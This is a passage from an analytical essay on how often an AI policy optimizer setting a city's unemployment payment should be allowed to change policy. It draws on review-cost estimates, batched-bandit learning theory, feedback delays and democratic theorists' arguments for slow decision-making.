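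Not everyone thought the delay was a loss. The American Foundry Society told the White House that the lower limit was unnecessary and would impose massive costs on metal casting, Bloomberg BNA reported. David Michaels, who ran OSHA, attributed the delay to the complexity of the economic analysis and feasibility studies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dangerous Dust and Deadly Delay*. The White House was not the only cause. More than nine and a half years passed between the start of OSHA's consultation with small businesses and the published proposal, and work on the rule was stalled for most of that time.

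The public gained very little from this wait. People could not comment formally until the White House released the draft, so the review postponed the debate. One year into the review, Public Citizen's *The White House Should Allow Public Debate on OSHA’s Silica Rule* (2012) called for the debate to start. If a council wants a review interval to give people time to think, it has to publish the optimizer's proposals at the start of the interval.

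### Are the predicted gains real?

The formula treats the value of an improvement as known, but in practice that value is a forecast. HM Treasury warns officials that benefits are typically lower than expected and requires them to reduce their estimates. Some predicted improvements would do harm, and delaying those increases welfare.

An optimizer is especially likely to overestimate gains because it picks the best-looking option out of many. Suppose it compares 100 equally good payment levels, and its estimates are typically off by 0.01 points of life satisfaction. Estimation error alone will make the best-looking level appear about 0.025 points better than the average, which is more than twice the gain in the worked example.

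Safety rules have a better record, according to a witness who was arguing for faster rulemaking. The witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that there was strong evidence that OSHA's rules on hazards such as asbestos and lead had protected workers at reasonable cost. But those rules dealt with substances known to cause serious illness, whereas an optimizer may act on a tiny difference between two predictions.

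One answer is to reduce every predicted gain by a fixed share. The evaluators in Dundee cut their wellbeing values by 40 per cent. The Scottish Government explained that this was partly to allow for optimism and partly because some people would have done better anyway. The same cut would reduce the loss from annual review to 3,000 WELLBYs per improvement. It would lengthen the best interval between reviews by just under a third, so even a large discount would not justify annual reviews where each one costs £2 million.

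How long a gain lasts can matter more. The formula counts whatever people miss during the wait as permanently lost. This is right when the people affected keep changing, since someone who is out of work only this spring can't collect next year's better payment. But if a change would make the same million people 0.01 points more satisfied for two years, until they got used to it, a six-month delay would postpone those two years without shortening them. The HM Treasury guidance discounts future wellbeing at 1.5 per cent a year, so the loss would be about 150 WELLBYs instead of 5,000.

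### Can a survey detect 0.01 points?

Losing a job or a spouse is associated with an average drop of 0.7 points in life satisfaction, according to the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* (2026). A gain of 0.01 points is one seventieth of that size, but two such gains a year for ten years would add up to 0.2 points, as much as the UK average fell between 2019 and 2025.

Researchers would struggle to tell whether any one of them happened. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and researchers compare 10,000 people under the new policy with 10,000 under the old one. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.055 points either way, more than five times the effect of 0.01 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, they would need about 630,000 people in each group, which is more people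 in total than the policy affects.

In its guidance, HM Treasury puts less confidence in estimates of how marginal changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, affect life satisfaction than in evidence on changes in a person's situation. An optimizer that looks for gains of 0.01 points would therefore be relying on the kind of WELLBY estimate that the Treasury considers less reliable.

But a small average can come from large effects on a few people. The Scottish Government evaluation puts the difference between unemployment and a full-time job at 0.46 points. If about 22,000 of the million people found full-time jobs because of the change, the total would again be 10,000 WELLBYs. Officials could count the jobs from tax records without a satisfaction survey, though they would still have to estimate how many of those people would have found work anyway.

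Evaluations done soon after a policy change often can't give a clear answer. In July 2026 the UK housing ministry assessed the Towns Fund, which had paid for projects such as libraries and leisure centres. Many projects were unfinished, and most results were not statistically significant, possibly because the samples were small, according to MHCLG's *Towns Fund Evaluation Value-for-Money Annex* (2026). The evaluators instead asked how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs.

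A council could ask the same question about how often it reviews policy. Moving from annual to quarterly review adds three reviews a year and cuts the average wait from six months to six weeks. If each review costs £2 million and two improvements arrive each year, the benefit covers the added cost when a typical improvement is worth at least 0.0006 points to each of the million people. If each review costs £65 million, the threshold rises to 0.02 points. The council may not know the true gain, but it can often judge whether the gain is likely to exceed either threshold.

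### Who waits?

WELLBYs give the same weight to each person and to each point on the scale (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, *Wellbeing in policy*, 2020), so a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8. The Treasury also applies the same price to everyone, regardless of income. One of its criteria for choosing a method was that the method should not disadvantage particular groups (HM Treasury, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*).

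This keeps benefits to poor people from counting for less because they can't pay as much. But it also treats very different delays as equal. If a million people each miss out on 0.01 points for six months, the loss is 5,000 WELLBYs, the same as if 10,000 people each miss out on a full point for six months. Hardly anyone in the first group would notice, while each person in the second goes without a gain larger than the usual drop from losing a job.

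The average wait can also mislead. If the imaginary city reviewed its payment once a year, the average wait for a better payment would be six months, but someone who was unemployed for four months between reviews would never get it. People who have just found work would gain from the delay, because they would keep their payments for longer under the old rule.

The people who lost from the delay in the silica rule were mostly not the people who gained from it. About two million workers were exposed to the dust, mostly in construction and sandblasting, according to Public Citizen. Their employers avoided compliance costs, which OSHA estimated at $1,242 a year for the average workplace, according to the Center for Public Integrity. OSHA's figure for net benefits subtracts those costs from the workers' gains, so it can't show who lost from the delay.

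The HM Treasury manual lets officials give extra weight to monetary gains for poorer households, so £1 for a group with half the median income counts as about £2.50. Putting the same weights on WELLBYs would risk counting poverty twice, since an extra £100 should already raise a poor person's life satisfaction by more than a rich person's.

A simpler remedy is to review some changes ahead of others. The council could promise a review within a month for any change that the optimizer predicts will be worth half a point or more to at least a few hundred people. Delays to these changes hurt individuals most, and the predictions behind them are the easiest for officials to check.

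### Is having a say worth something in itself?

So far, the calculation has counted only the welfare lost during a review. HM Treasury lists trust in institutions and the ability to influence decisions among the things that matter for wellbeing. If people are more satisfied with their lives because they can object to a change before it happens, the calculation has left out a benefit of the review.

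Even a small benefit from being able to object could justify the reviews. With a £2 million review every six and a half weeks, waiting and reviews together cost £32 million a year, or about 2,500 WELLBYs. Spread over a million people, that is 0.0025 points of life satisfaction each. If the chance to object raised everyone's life satisfaction by more than that, the reviews would be worthwhile even if they never improved a decision. No survey could confirm or rule out an effect that small. WELLBYs also don't measure whether people have a right to be consulted, which they may believe they do even if it makes no one happier.

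Counting this benefit could favour either faster or slower change. Suppose a review costs £10 million and people value taking part in it at £8 million. The net cost is then £2 million, and the best interval between reviews falls from 14.5 weeks to 6.5. A longer interval makes sense if people instead value the time between reviews, when they can get used to one change and discuss it before the next one.

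## How well can an optimizer do if it may change policy only a few times?

The calculation in the last section measured the loss from delaying improvements that the policy optimizer had already found. But an optimizer must first find improvements by trying settings on people and observing the results, and a limit on changes could slow this learning.

Suppose the imaginary city writes to people who may be entitled to a benefit. It has two versions of the letter and doesn't know which one persuades more people to claim. If it settles on one too soon, it may never discover that the other works better, but as long as it keeps testing both, half of the recipients get the worse letter. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best while playing them.

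The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse the total outcome is than if the best option had been used from the start. If 50 per cent of people claim after letter A and 60 per cent after letter B, sending letter A to 10,000 people gives a regret of 1,000 claims.

An ordinary bandit algorithm can change its choice after every person. In the batched version, the city divides the recipients into M batches and may change its rule only between them, which allows M − 1 changes. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues analysed this version in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016) with clinical trials in mind, because doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next.

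The method is called explore-then-commit. In the first batch, the city sends each letter to half of the people. At the review, it compares the two claim rates and checks whether the difference is too large to be chance. If it is, everyone gets the better letter from then on. If it isn't, the city splits the next batch evenly and compares again, using all the results so far. At the last review, the city picks whichever letter has the higher average, however small the difference, because no later decision could use more test results.

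With two batches, the city only has to choose how many people, n, to put in the first. If one letter is far worse than the other, the test loses up to about n claims. After the test, chance can still shift the measured difference between the letters by about 1/√n, so the city may easily choose the wrong letter when the true difference is about that small. It then loses about 1/√n claims per person for the rest of the programme, or about T/√n in total, where T is the number of people. A larger test raises the first loss and lowers the second, and the two are equal when n is T to the power 2/3. For a million people, that means testing on 10,000 and risking a regret of about 10,000 claims.

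Perchet and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable worst-case regret with M batches grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)), apart from logarithmic factors. The table applies this rate to a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms, so its figures are useful for comparing rows but don't predict actual losses.

| Batches | Number of people before each review | Worst-case regret | Worst-case regret with equal intervals |
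|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 | 333,000 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 | 200,000 |
| Unlimited | Review after every person | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two batches are ten times as bad as unlimited changes, three are 2.7 times as bad, and four are 1.6 times as bad. Each extra batch reduces this multiple to roughly its square root. Repeated square roots soon bring even a very large number close to 1, so the number of batches has to grow only as log log T, the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of people. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if T were 10^82, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, log log T would be only about 5.24.

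Simulations support the theory, with some qualifications. Perchet and colleagues compared their five-batch schedule with UCB2, a standard algorithm that used roughly 50 batches. With normally distributed outcomes and between 10,000 and 40,000 participants, the five-batch schedule had lower regret. UCB2 usually did better in other settings, but it required many more reviews.

A real optimizer would choose among more than two options. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of them. Regret grows with the square root of the number of options whether or not the system works in batches, so 100 possible payments make learning harder without worsening the effect of the limit. They also found that a system gains almost nothing by choosing its review dates as results come in, so a council could publish the dates years ahead.

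The best letter may also differ from person to person. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (Arya, 2025) presents a method that predicts each person's response from those of the most similar people in earlier batches, and proves that its regret is close to the lowest possible. Under her assumptions, if four characteristics matter and near-ties between the letters are rare, regret for a million people is on the order of 32,000 with two batches, 14,000 with three and 10,000 with unlimited changes. Limiting the number of changes raises regret by a smaller proportion than when one letter is best for everyone, because personalization slows learning even when changes are unlimited.

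### Why the first review should come early

If the city writes to 100,000 people a year, the four-batch schedule calls for reviews after about six days, seven and a half months, and four years. The first review comes early because the city knows nothing at first and could be sending a terrible letter. Once it has tested both letters on 63,000 people, any difference it has failed to notice must be small, so it can leave its choice in place for years without losing much.

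A council that reviews at equal intervals ignores this. With four equal batches, the first review comes after two and a half years, and if one letter is useless, 125,000 people will have received it by then. To hold its first review after 1,600 people, the council would need more than 600 equal intervals.

Public bodies mostly review policy at regular intervals, as the parking and road-charging schemes described earlier do, and they could keep doing so. If the city kept its four equal intervals and added reviews after 1,600 and 63,000 people, its worst-case regret would again be of order 1,600.

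*Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies the case in which someone other than the optimizer sets the dates for policy changes. It measures how difficult a schedule is by comparing the number of people in each batch, the period between two possible changes, with the number observed before it. If no batch is much larger than all earlier batches combined, regret is about as low as with unlimited changes, apart from logarithmic factors. A schedule that reviews policy each time the total number of people observed doubles meets this condition.

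Doubling also helps when nobody knows how long a programme will last. The schedules in the table depend on T, so a council that plans for ten years may have no reviews left in year eleven. The harm is limited at first. If a four-batch programme designed for a million people served four million, its worst-case regret would be of order 6,300, about twice that of a schedule designed for the longer period. A council that uses doubling does not need to know T in advance. Starting after 1,000 people, it would need about ten reviews to reach a million and two more to reach four million.

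Thompson sampling gives each option to people in proportion to the probability that it is the best one, so a letter that looks bad becomes rare without disappearing at once. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) proves that a batched version, which needs no end date, has worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, with a number of batches that grows at most as log T.

Log T batches also help when one option is clearly better, because a system that can act on evidence immediately then loses very little. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) finds that beyond a fixed multiple of log T batches, further changes reduce regret in this case by at most a constant factor.

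All these results assume that the system can move from any option to any other at a review. A step cap would prevent that. If the city could change a payment by at most 5 at a time, moving it from 100 to 150 would take ten changes, even if the city knew after one review that 150 was right.

### When one decision leads to another

In a bandit problem, what the city does for one person has no later consequences. Many programmes instead involve a sequence of linked decisions, which reinforcement learning can deal with. For example, a jobseeker may get a letter, then a meeting, then a training course, and the right course may depend on what happened at the meeting.

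Qiao and colleagues showed that a system can still learn with few changes, though it needs more than in the previous case. Let H be the number of stages, S the number of situations a person can be in, and A the number of actions available. Their method changes its rule about H × S × A × log log T times, and its regret grows with the square root of T, as it would with unlimited changes. They proved that any method with regret of that order needs about as many changes. Any method whose regret grows more slowly than T, even if faster than the square root of T, needs about H × S × A changes.

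With five stages, eight situations and three actions, H × S × A is 120. Ignoring constant factors, that means 120 policy changes, which would take 30 years in a city that allowed one a quarter. The method is also impractical as it stands because it has to check every possible rule, and even this small example has about 12 billion billion.

But a council can hold far fewer reviews than there are rule changes. Qiao and colleagues distinguish the number of times a rule changes from the number of checkpoints at which someone decides what to do next. At each checkpoint, the system can fix a series of trial rules and the number of people who will go through each. A version of their method needs only about H + log log T checkpoints, or around eight in this example. If the council was willing to approve a programme of experiments in advance, a frequency cap that counts every change would therefore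 slow learning much more than a long review interval would. Approving such a programme is a lot to ask of councillors, because they would have to accept trial rules that nobody expects to be best for the people going through them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that, however the system is designed, the minimum number of deployments grows almost in proportion to H, the number of stages. A deployment is a round in which the system puts a policy into use and collects a large batch of data. The result holds even if the system may assign different rules to people at random. They explain that a system cannot learn about late stages until it has a policy that gets people there. They give the example of a patient who abandons treatment because the early part isn't working, so doctors collect too little data to improve the later part.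 Similarly, officials in the city can't compare training courses if hardly anyone turns up to the meeting that leads to them.

There are too many possible situations to count once the city records people's age, health, savings and work history, so researchers often assume that a modest number of features, d, is enough to predict what will happen. Under that assumption, *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of changes to about d × H × log K, where K is the number of people who go through the sequence. Gao, Xie and colleagues wanted few changes partly because experts must approve a change of medical policy. They also proved that any method whose average regret per person shrinks towards zero needs about d × H / log d changes.

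Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, obtained a similar result under weaker assumptions. Their system changes its rule only when a measure of what it has learned about some stage has doubled. Going from one observation to a million takes only about 20 doublings, so the number of changes stays small. A council could likewise call a review whenever the evidence has doubled, instead of on a fixed date.

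### When the better option changes

Explore-then-commit never tests a rejected option again. Suppose the city settles on letter A, and two years later a new online form makes letter B ten percentage points better than letter A. The city then loses 10,000 claims a year and can't tell, because nobody gets letter B any more.

The city could detect a gap between the letters if it kept sending letter B to 1 per cent of people, or 1,000 a year. Within about ten weeks it would have about 200 responses to letter B, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of ten points. Even if letter B had been ten points worse all along, the check would have reduced claims by only 100 a year. But the city can act on what it learns only at a review, and under the four-batch schedule the last review is after four years.

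An optimizer that may change policy at any time copes fairly well with occasional shifts. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) reports that the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as √(N × K × T), where N is the number of stable periods, K the number of options and T the number of people. For two letters and a million people, going from one stable period to four only doubles the regret, from about 1,400 to 2,800. The paper also proves that a popular method that relies only on recent results fails to achieve this rate even with a single shift.

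Some loss is unavoidable whenever conditions shift, because a system needs time to notice the shift. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) proves that each shift adds regret that grows with the logarithm of T, even if the system may change policy as often as it likes. When the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, as in the payment example in the last section, a late response adds a loss of that size in every period of delay. If policy can change only at scheduled reviews, the wait for the next review adds to the time needed for detection. The number of reviews a council needs therefore depends on how often conditions shift, so at a steady rate of shifts, a programme that runs twice as long needs about twice as many.

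Qiao and Wu also studied the extreme case, in which outcomes can follow any pattern. For example, a coin toss before each batch might decide which letter works during that batch. A system that must choose beforehand will be right half the time. Over B equal batches, however, one letter will have won more often by luck, typically by about √B batches of T/B people each, so the system's regret compared with that letter is about T/√B. With a million people, four equal batches give a regret of order 500,000. Reducing it to 10,000 would take 10,000 batches, whereas a single review is enough in a stable world.

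Their general formula is the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. For a given number of reviews, this is smallest when the batches are equally long. Equal intervals, which do badly when conditions are stable, are therefore the safest choice when conditions can change in any way. Few public programmes are as unpredictable as a coin toss, so a council that expects some drift could hold several early reviews and then hold the rest at regular intervals.

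Changing policy may also cost money, for example to reprint forms or retrain caseworkers. This hardly matters in a stable problem, because a good system soon stops switching. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that a fixed charge per switch has a negligible effect on the minimum regret in such problems. When outcomes can follow any pattern, the system has to keep switching. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) proves that the sum of regret and switching costs must then grow as T to the power 2/3, ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 1 million people, that is on the order of 10,000, ten times the figure when switching is free.

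Gradual drift has a similar effect on a system that sees few outcomes. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) proposes a method whose regret grows as T × (V/B)^(1/3), where V is the total amount of drift and B is the number of outcomes the system may observe. To halve its regret, the system would need eight times as many outcomes. A city may therefore lose more by cutting surveys to save money than by holding fewer reviews.

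Drift is also a problem when each decision affects later ones. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) cites a lower bound on regret for reinforcement learning that grows as T to the power 2/3 in a drifting environment, compared with the square root of T in a stable one.

### When outcomes arrive late

The city can count claims within weeks, but it may have to wait six months to learn whether a letter helped someone find a job. Its first review would still cover 1,600 people, but another 50,000 would get letters before the results for those 1,600 came in. The city could avoid this by testing the new letter on a small group and sending everyone else the old one.

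Late outcomes make frequent changes less useful. Perchet and colleagues discuss a trial that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. With their schedule, such a trial would take a year and a half. The UCB2 algorithm could need as many as 56 batches, or 28 years at six months each.

A system that keeps making changes while it waits for results can also become unstable. Suppose the imaginary city pays 100 a week, the best payment is 120, and surveys take 26 weeks to show a payment's effect. Each week the optimizer moves the payment by 10 per cent of the gap it measures. It reaches 120 after ten weeks, but the surveys still reflect the payment of 100, so it keeps raising the payment, which peaks at 163 in week 36. No single change up to that point exceeds 2, so an official who reviewed the changes one at a time would see nothing alarming. The optimizer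 then cuts the payment too far, and it continues to overshoot in alternating directions, by more each time.

Control theory has a standard condition for this. Let x be the gap between the payment and its best level, k the speed of correction, and L the delay. The system responds to the gap as it was L ago, so the rate at which the gap changes is

x′(t) = −k × x(t − L)

The swings die out only if k × L is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the payment swings around its best level forever. One full swing then takes 2π/k, and the delay, π/(2k), is a quarter of that. As the payment passes through its best level, the surveys therefore show the largest gap, and the optimizer changes the payment fastest when it should leave it unchanged.

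With a delay of half a year, k must stay below about 3.14 a year, so the optimizer can correct at most about 6 per cent of the measured gap each week. If the delay doubles, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. Staying below these limits only keeps the swings from growing. To avoid overshooting at all, k × L must be no more than about 0.37, which allows a correction of about 1.4 per cent a week with the half-year delay.

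With such small steps, at 1 per cent a week, the payment would reach only about 113 after 18 months. The optimizer could instead make a larger change and wait for its result. If it corrected half the gap at once and half the remaining gap every six months, the payment would go from 100 to 110, 115, 117.50 and, after 18 months, 118.75. It would never overshoot, because each correction would take the previous one into account. A frequency cap that matches the delay can therefore bring people closer to the best payment sooner than weekly changes under a tight step cap. However, if the estimate behind the first step is wrong, a step of 10 causes a larger error than a small step would.

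An optimizer could also track changes whose effects have not yet appeared and subtract their predicted effects from the measured gap. This would allow faster correction, but only if the predictions were good.

### When people adapt to the rule

Batched bandit theory assumes that people in the last batch respond to a letter the same way as people in the first, but people learn how a rule works and change what they do. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that, as a result, patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another.

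Suppose letter B warns people that they must reply within 14 days or lose the benefit. At first, 60 per cent of recipients claim, compared with 50 per cent for letter A. The first review, after 1,600 people, would probably detect this difference, and the city would switch everyone to letter B. Over the following year, people learn that the city accepts late claims and stop taking the deadline seriously. The claim rate for letter B falls to 45 per cent. The city now receives 5,000 fewer claims a year than it would with letter A, because the test included enough people but ended too soon to detect the decline.

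Even a test on 100,000 people would have given the same wrong answer in the first week. Where people are likely to adapt, the first test has to last until they have adapted, which conflicts with the advice to hold the first review early. The city could use the early review only to drop a clearly harmful option, and wait a year before committing to a winner.

Frequent changes make this kind of learning harder. If the optimizer resets the payment every Monday, recipients never have time to work out how a payment of 110 affects their rent or their choice of job. The optimizer will then measure how people react to a surprise, and may choose a payment that would do badly once they were used to it.

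## Why do democratic theorists defend slow decisions, and what do their critics answer?

The calculations so far treat waiting as a drawback that a council accepts in exchange for oversight. Many democratic theorists think the time is useful in itself, because people need it to think, to organize, to plan their lives and to accept decisions they dislike. These are separate arguments for different limits.

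Writers on slow democratic decisions had parliaments and courts in mind, and few treated time as a subject in its own right. In *When Is Democracy?*, Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026) looked at companions to political philosophy and democratic theory and did not, at first sight, come across the term "time".

### Time to judge well

In a 1787 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that legislatures wait twelve months between writing out an ordinary bill in its final form and passing it, without changing a word in the meantime. If circumstances called for more speed, two thirds of both houses could pass the bill early.

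The only reason Jefferson gave for waiting was that "the instability of our laws is really an immense evil", which is a complaint about how often laws change, not how wise they are. But the main part of his letter, on the new US Constitution, describes how a wait could improve a decision. One option he considered was to let the people examine the draft, find out which parts they generally disliked, and send their deputies back to write another.

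That second procedure lets objections change the text. Under the twelve-month rule the text is frozen, so a legislature that found a mistake in the third month could only pass the bill unchanged or reject it. Freezing would work badly for a policy optimizer. Suppose the imaginary city's system proposes in January to raise the payment to 110, and rents then go up. By the following January the best payment may be 118, but the council could vote only on 110. A long wait makes more sense for the system's goal, or for the range within which it may move the payment, because these stay relevant for years.

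The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) defends careful judgement more directly in *Principles of Legislation*. He compares lawmaking to marriage in the Book of Common Prayer, which nobody should enter "carelessly, lightly or wantonly". Law affects the freedom and interests of everyone in the community, he argues, so a hasty or badly designed law can cause harm and injustice.

The obvious reply is that delay does not guarantee deliberation. *Two Slowness-es of Democracy* (2017), an essay in the arts magazine The Brooklyn Rail, distinguishes the slowness built into democracy by design from the slowness caused by its malfunction. Public deliberation takes time, but when institutions fail to deliberate, people are right to be impatient with them.

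Waldron himself described such a parliament in a lecture in Auckland, reported in Maxim Institute's *Real Issues No. 312* (2008). He complained that debate in New Zealand's Parliament had become perfunctory and that members simply stated positions they had settled beforehand. A twelve-month wait before such a debate would delay the decision without adding any thought. The White House review of the silica rule, which delayed public comment, had a similar defect.

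Only evidence can show how often a pause leads to a better decision, but the argument from judgement implies that people must see the proposal before the decision and have few enough proposals to examine each one. If the council's quarterly meeting lasts four hours and the system has made thirteen changes, members have about 18 minutes for each, compared with the whole meeting for a single change. The argument therefore supports a frequency cap, combined with notice before the vote. It supports a step cap only as a way to limit the harm from mistakes, because councillors can misjudge a change of 2 per cent as easily as one of 20 per cent, though the smaller change will usually do less harm.

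### Time to organize

Councillors can think carefully about a decision and still be unfair to people who would have opposed it but heard about it too late. Waldron's 2009 essay *Representative Lawmaking* discusses campaigners who try to change the law through a court, where they can present the change as a matter of interpretation. He thinks they have a responsibility not to "steal a march" on their opponents in this way, and should submit the proposal to honest debate in a forum that everyone knows. He is concerned with the choice of forum, but a fast AI system can also change policy before opponents hear about it.

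Suppose a claimants' group in the imaginary city meets once a month. The system cuts the payment on a Monday, and members notice at the end of the week. They may have to wait four weeks for their next meeting, and then need another month to collect signatures. By the time they hand in their petition, about nine weeks after the cut, the system has changed the payment about nine more times, and the council can truthfully answer that it no longer pays the amount they object to.

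Participants in research for the New Zealand Law Society's *The rule of law and good legislation* complained that successive governments had rushed policy and lawmaking, even for significant reforms. As a result, the public might have little or no say before the government decided to change the law, and officials might lack time to assess the alternatives.

In his Auckland lecture, Waldron linked "constant recourse to urgency" with other missing safeguards. New Zealand has no second chamber, for example, and its courts can't strike down legislation. According to the Maxim Institute, he conceded that each of these features might be justifiable on its own but argued that people must look at their cumulative effect. A council could lose its safeguards in the same way. It might drop public hearings because members still vote on every change, and later drop the votes because someone can still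 switch the AI system off.

Even defenders of careful lawmaking accept exceptions. In *Fast track legislation* (2009), the House of Lords Constitution Committee agreed that exceptional circumstances sometimes call for a faster timetable. But it saw obvious risks, especially in bills that deal with a complex social and legal problem, which would often include bills on unemployment benefits.

Critics answer that delay gives time to people who dislike a proposed change but does nothing for people who dislike the rule already in force. Slow procedures therefore create status quo bias, a tilt in favour of existing arrangements. If the present payment of 100 is too low, every extra month of consultation prolongs a policy that recipients object to, even though nobody may ever have consulted them about it.

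Jefferson's rule could also protect a hasty law. If two thirds of both houses passed a harsh measure in a week of panic, a simple majority that wanted to repeal it would have to wait twelve months. Just over a third of one house could keep it in force until then. That fits poorly with his principle, stated in the same letter, that the will of the majority should always prevail.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias that works well for numerical settings. People who think that raising a number would do harm are asked whether lowering it would also do harm. If they say yes, they should explain why the present number is the best one. A council that pays a benefit of 100 and resists both 95 and 105 would need such an explanation. It might have a good one, for instance that recipients have signed leases they can afford only on 100, but "we need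 more time" would not be enough.

People need time to organize, which is a reason for a frequency cap that leaves an ordinary group enough time between changes to learn of one, meet and respond. Notice before the vote would also help. A step cap could make opposition harder. A campaign could fill a hall to protest against one cut of 19 per cent, but it would struggle to do so four times a year for cuts of 5 per cent, which add up to almost the same loss. To be fair to people who oppose an existing setting, the council could also let residents put it on the agenda by petition.

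### Rules that people can plan around

James Madison wrote *Federalist 62* (1788) to defend the proposed US Senate as a way to make national policy steadier. He argued that choosing their own lawmakers does people little good if the laws change so often that nobody who knows the law today can guess what it will be tomorrow. Laws are supposed to guide action, he reasoned, and people can't follow a rule that they hardly know and that keeps changing.

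He also thought frequent changes benefit "the moneyed few", because those who watch for each new regulation on commerce or revenue and can trace its consequences profit from other people's work. In the imaginary city, a landlord who subscribed to the payment data could raise rents the day after an increase, before most tenants had heard of it.

Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, went further and treated constancy as one of the conditions a system of rules must meet to count as law. In his story, a king called Rex tries to replace the old legal order and keeps failing. As London Review of Books' *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* retells it, Rex first settles disputes one by one, so nobody can tell what principles he is following. Then he makes general rules but keeps them secret. Fuller derived eight requirements from such failures, including that laws stay relatively stable over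 time and that officials follow them.

An optimizer could violate both at once. If it rewrote the job-search rules every Monday and caseworkers took three weeks to learn each version, they would always enforce rules three versions out of date. Claimants could then lose money for breaking a rule that no longer existed.

But a fixed number doesn't always make life predictable. If prices rise by 10 per cent in a year, a payment that stays at 100 will buy only what 91 bought at the start. A payment that followed prices every month would change twelve times in that year and make budgeting easier. People need to be able to predict how a rule will affect their own lives, and sometimes the rule has to change often to make that possible.

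This reply is strong where a published formula determines each change, as with parking prices in San Francisco, but weaker for an optimizer that learns. A recipient can look up the inflation rate but cannot foresee that the system will find 104 works better than 103.

A tenant who signs a one-year lease mainly needs to know how low the payment could fall before the lease ends. It could fall from 100 to about 81 under a step cap of 5 per cent a quarter, but only to 90 under a 10 per cent limit on the total change in a year. A frequency cap of one change a year would set no floor, because that change could be any size. Planning therefore requires a cap on total movement and a waiting period before cuts take effect. A frequency cap matters mainly for rules that people have to learn, such as the evidence a claimant must supply.

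Jefferson's remedy only partly addresses his complaint. A twelve-month wait would give everyone a year's warning, and a legislature might abandon some bills during that year. But the wait would not cap the number of laws. After the first year, a legislature that finished a bill every week could still pass one every week.

### Decisions that people can call their own

People sometimes accept a decision they voted against because they know who made it and took part in making it. Waldron's essay describes what this requires. A legislature is publicly dedicated to making law, and a country can tell its citizens, "This is where the laws are made and changed." Judges also change the law, but officially they only apply it, so the public has no agreed way to hold them to account as lawmakers. Waldron draws on John Rawls's principle that the legitimacy of institutions should not depend on widespread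 mistakes about how they work.

He also cares about the size of the body that makes the laws. The US Supreme Court has nine members and Congress has 535, and he believes most people would want an assembly of hundreds to make the laws, however unruly. He prefers Machiavelli's view that good laws can come out of tumult to the common complaint that large assemblies produce a mess. Hundreds of people need time to speak and hear each other, so an assembly that large will be somewhat slow.

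An optimizer's changes could easily escape this kind of attention. If the benefits office described each Monday's new payment as a "calibration", few residents would recognize it as a political decision, even though it would determine how much unemployed people had to live on and for how long. Residents also wouldn't know where to contest it.

*Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (Saward, 2015) quotes anti-austerity protesters in Spain who said they would go "slowly because we want to all go together". They meant that how people reach a decision matters as much as the result.

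Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attacks a version of this idea in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). American lawyers often defend strict procedures for government agencies as a way to make agencies legitimate and stop special interests from capturing them. Bagley accepts that procedures play some part in both, but argues that they do so less directly than lawyers assume and can make the original problems worse. In the imaginary city, a hearing on every payment change would give a business association with paid staff a regular chance to object. Recipients might find it harder to attend if the hearings were always across town on a weekday morning. The council would be treating procedure as an end in itself if it then cited the number of hearings as proof of its legitimacy.

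Slow procedures can also weaken a government's legitimacy when they stop it from solving problems. In his research proposal *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, Van Kersbergen argues that governments can either bypass democratic procedures to act faster or keep slow procedures and solve problems less effectively. He expects either choice to deepen public disenchantment, and he thinks research on disenchantment has paid too little attention to poor policy results.

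The argument from ownership therefore requires little delay. It requires an identifiable body that sets the goal, announces changes as changes, and answers for them. A council that had openly debated and approved a payment range of 90 to 110 could meet that standard even if the payment changed every hour. Limiting how often the payment changes would help only if the changes were so frequent that residents could no longer connect them with anything the council had approved.

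### The rhythm of politics

The political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued in *What Time Is It?* (1997) that political time is "out of synch" with the pace of the economy and popular culture. Markets and fashions depend on innovation and replacement, whereas democratic politics has to bring many different interests together, which takes long discussion. Saward reports that Wolin warned against abandoning the pace of deliberation for that of the economy.

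The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls this problem desynchronization, meaning that parts of society run at speeds that no longer fit together. He thinks social, economic and technological change has become too fast for existing democratic institutions to steer, and that it leaves less time for political decisions. William Scheuerman agrees and worries that power will move from legislatures to executives.

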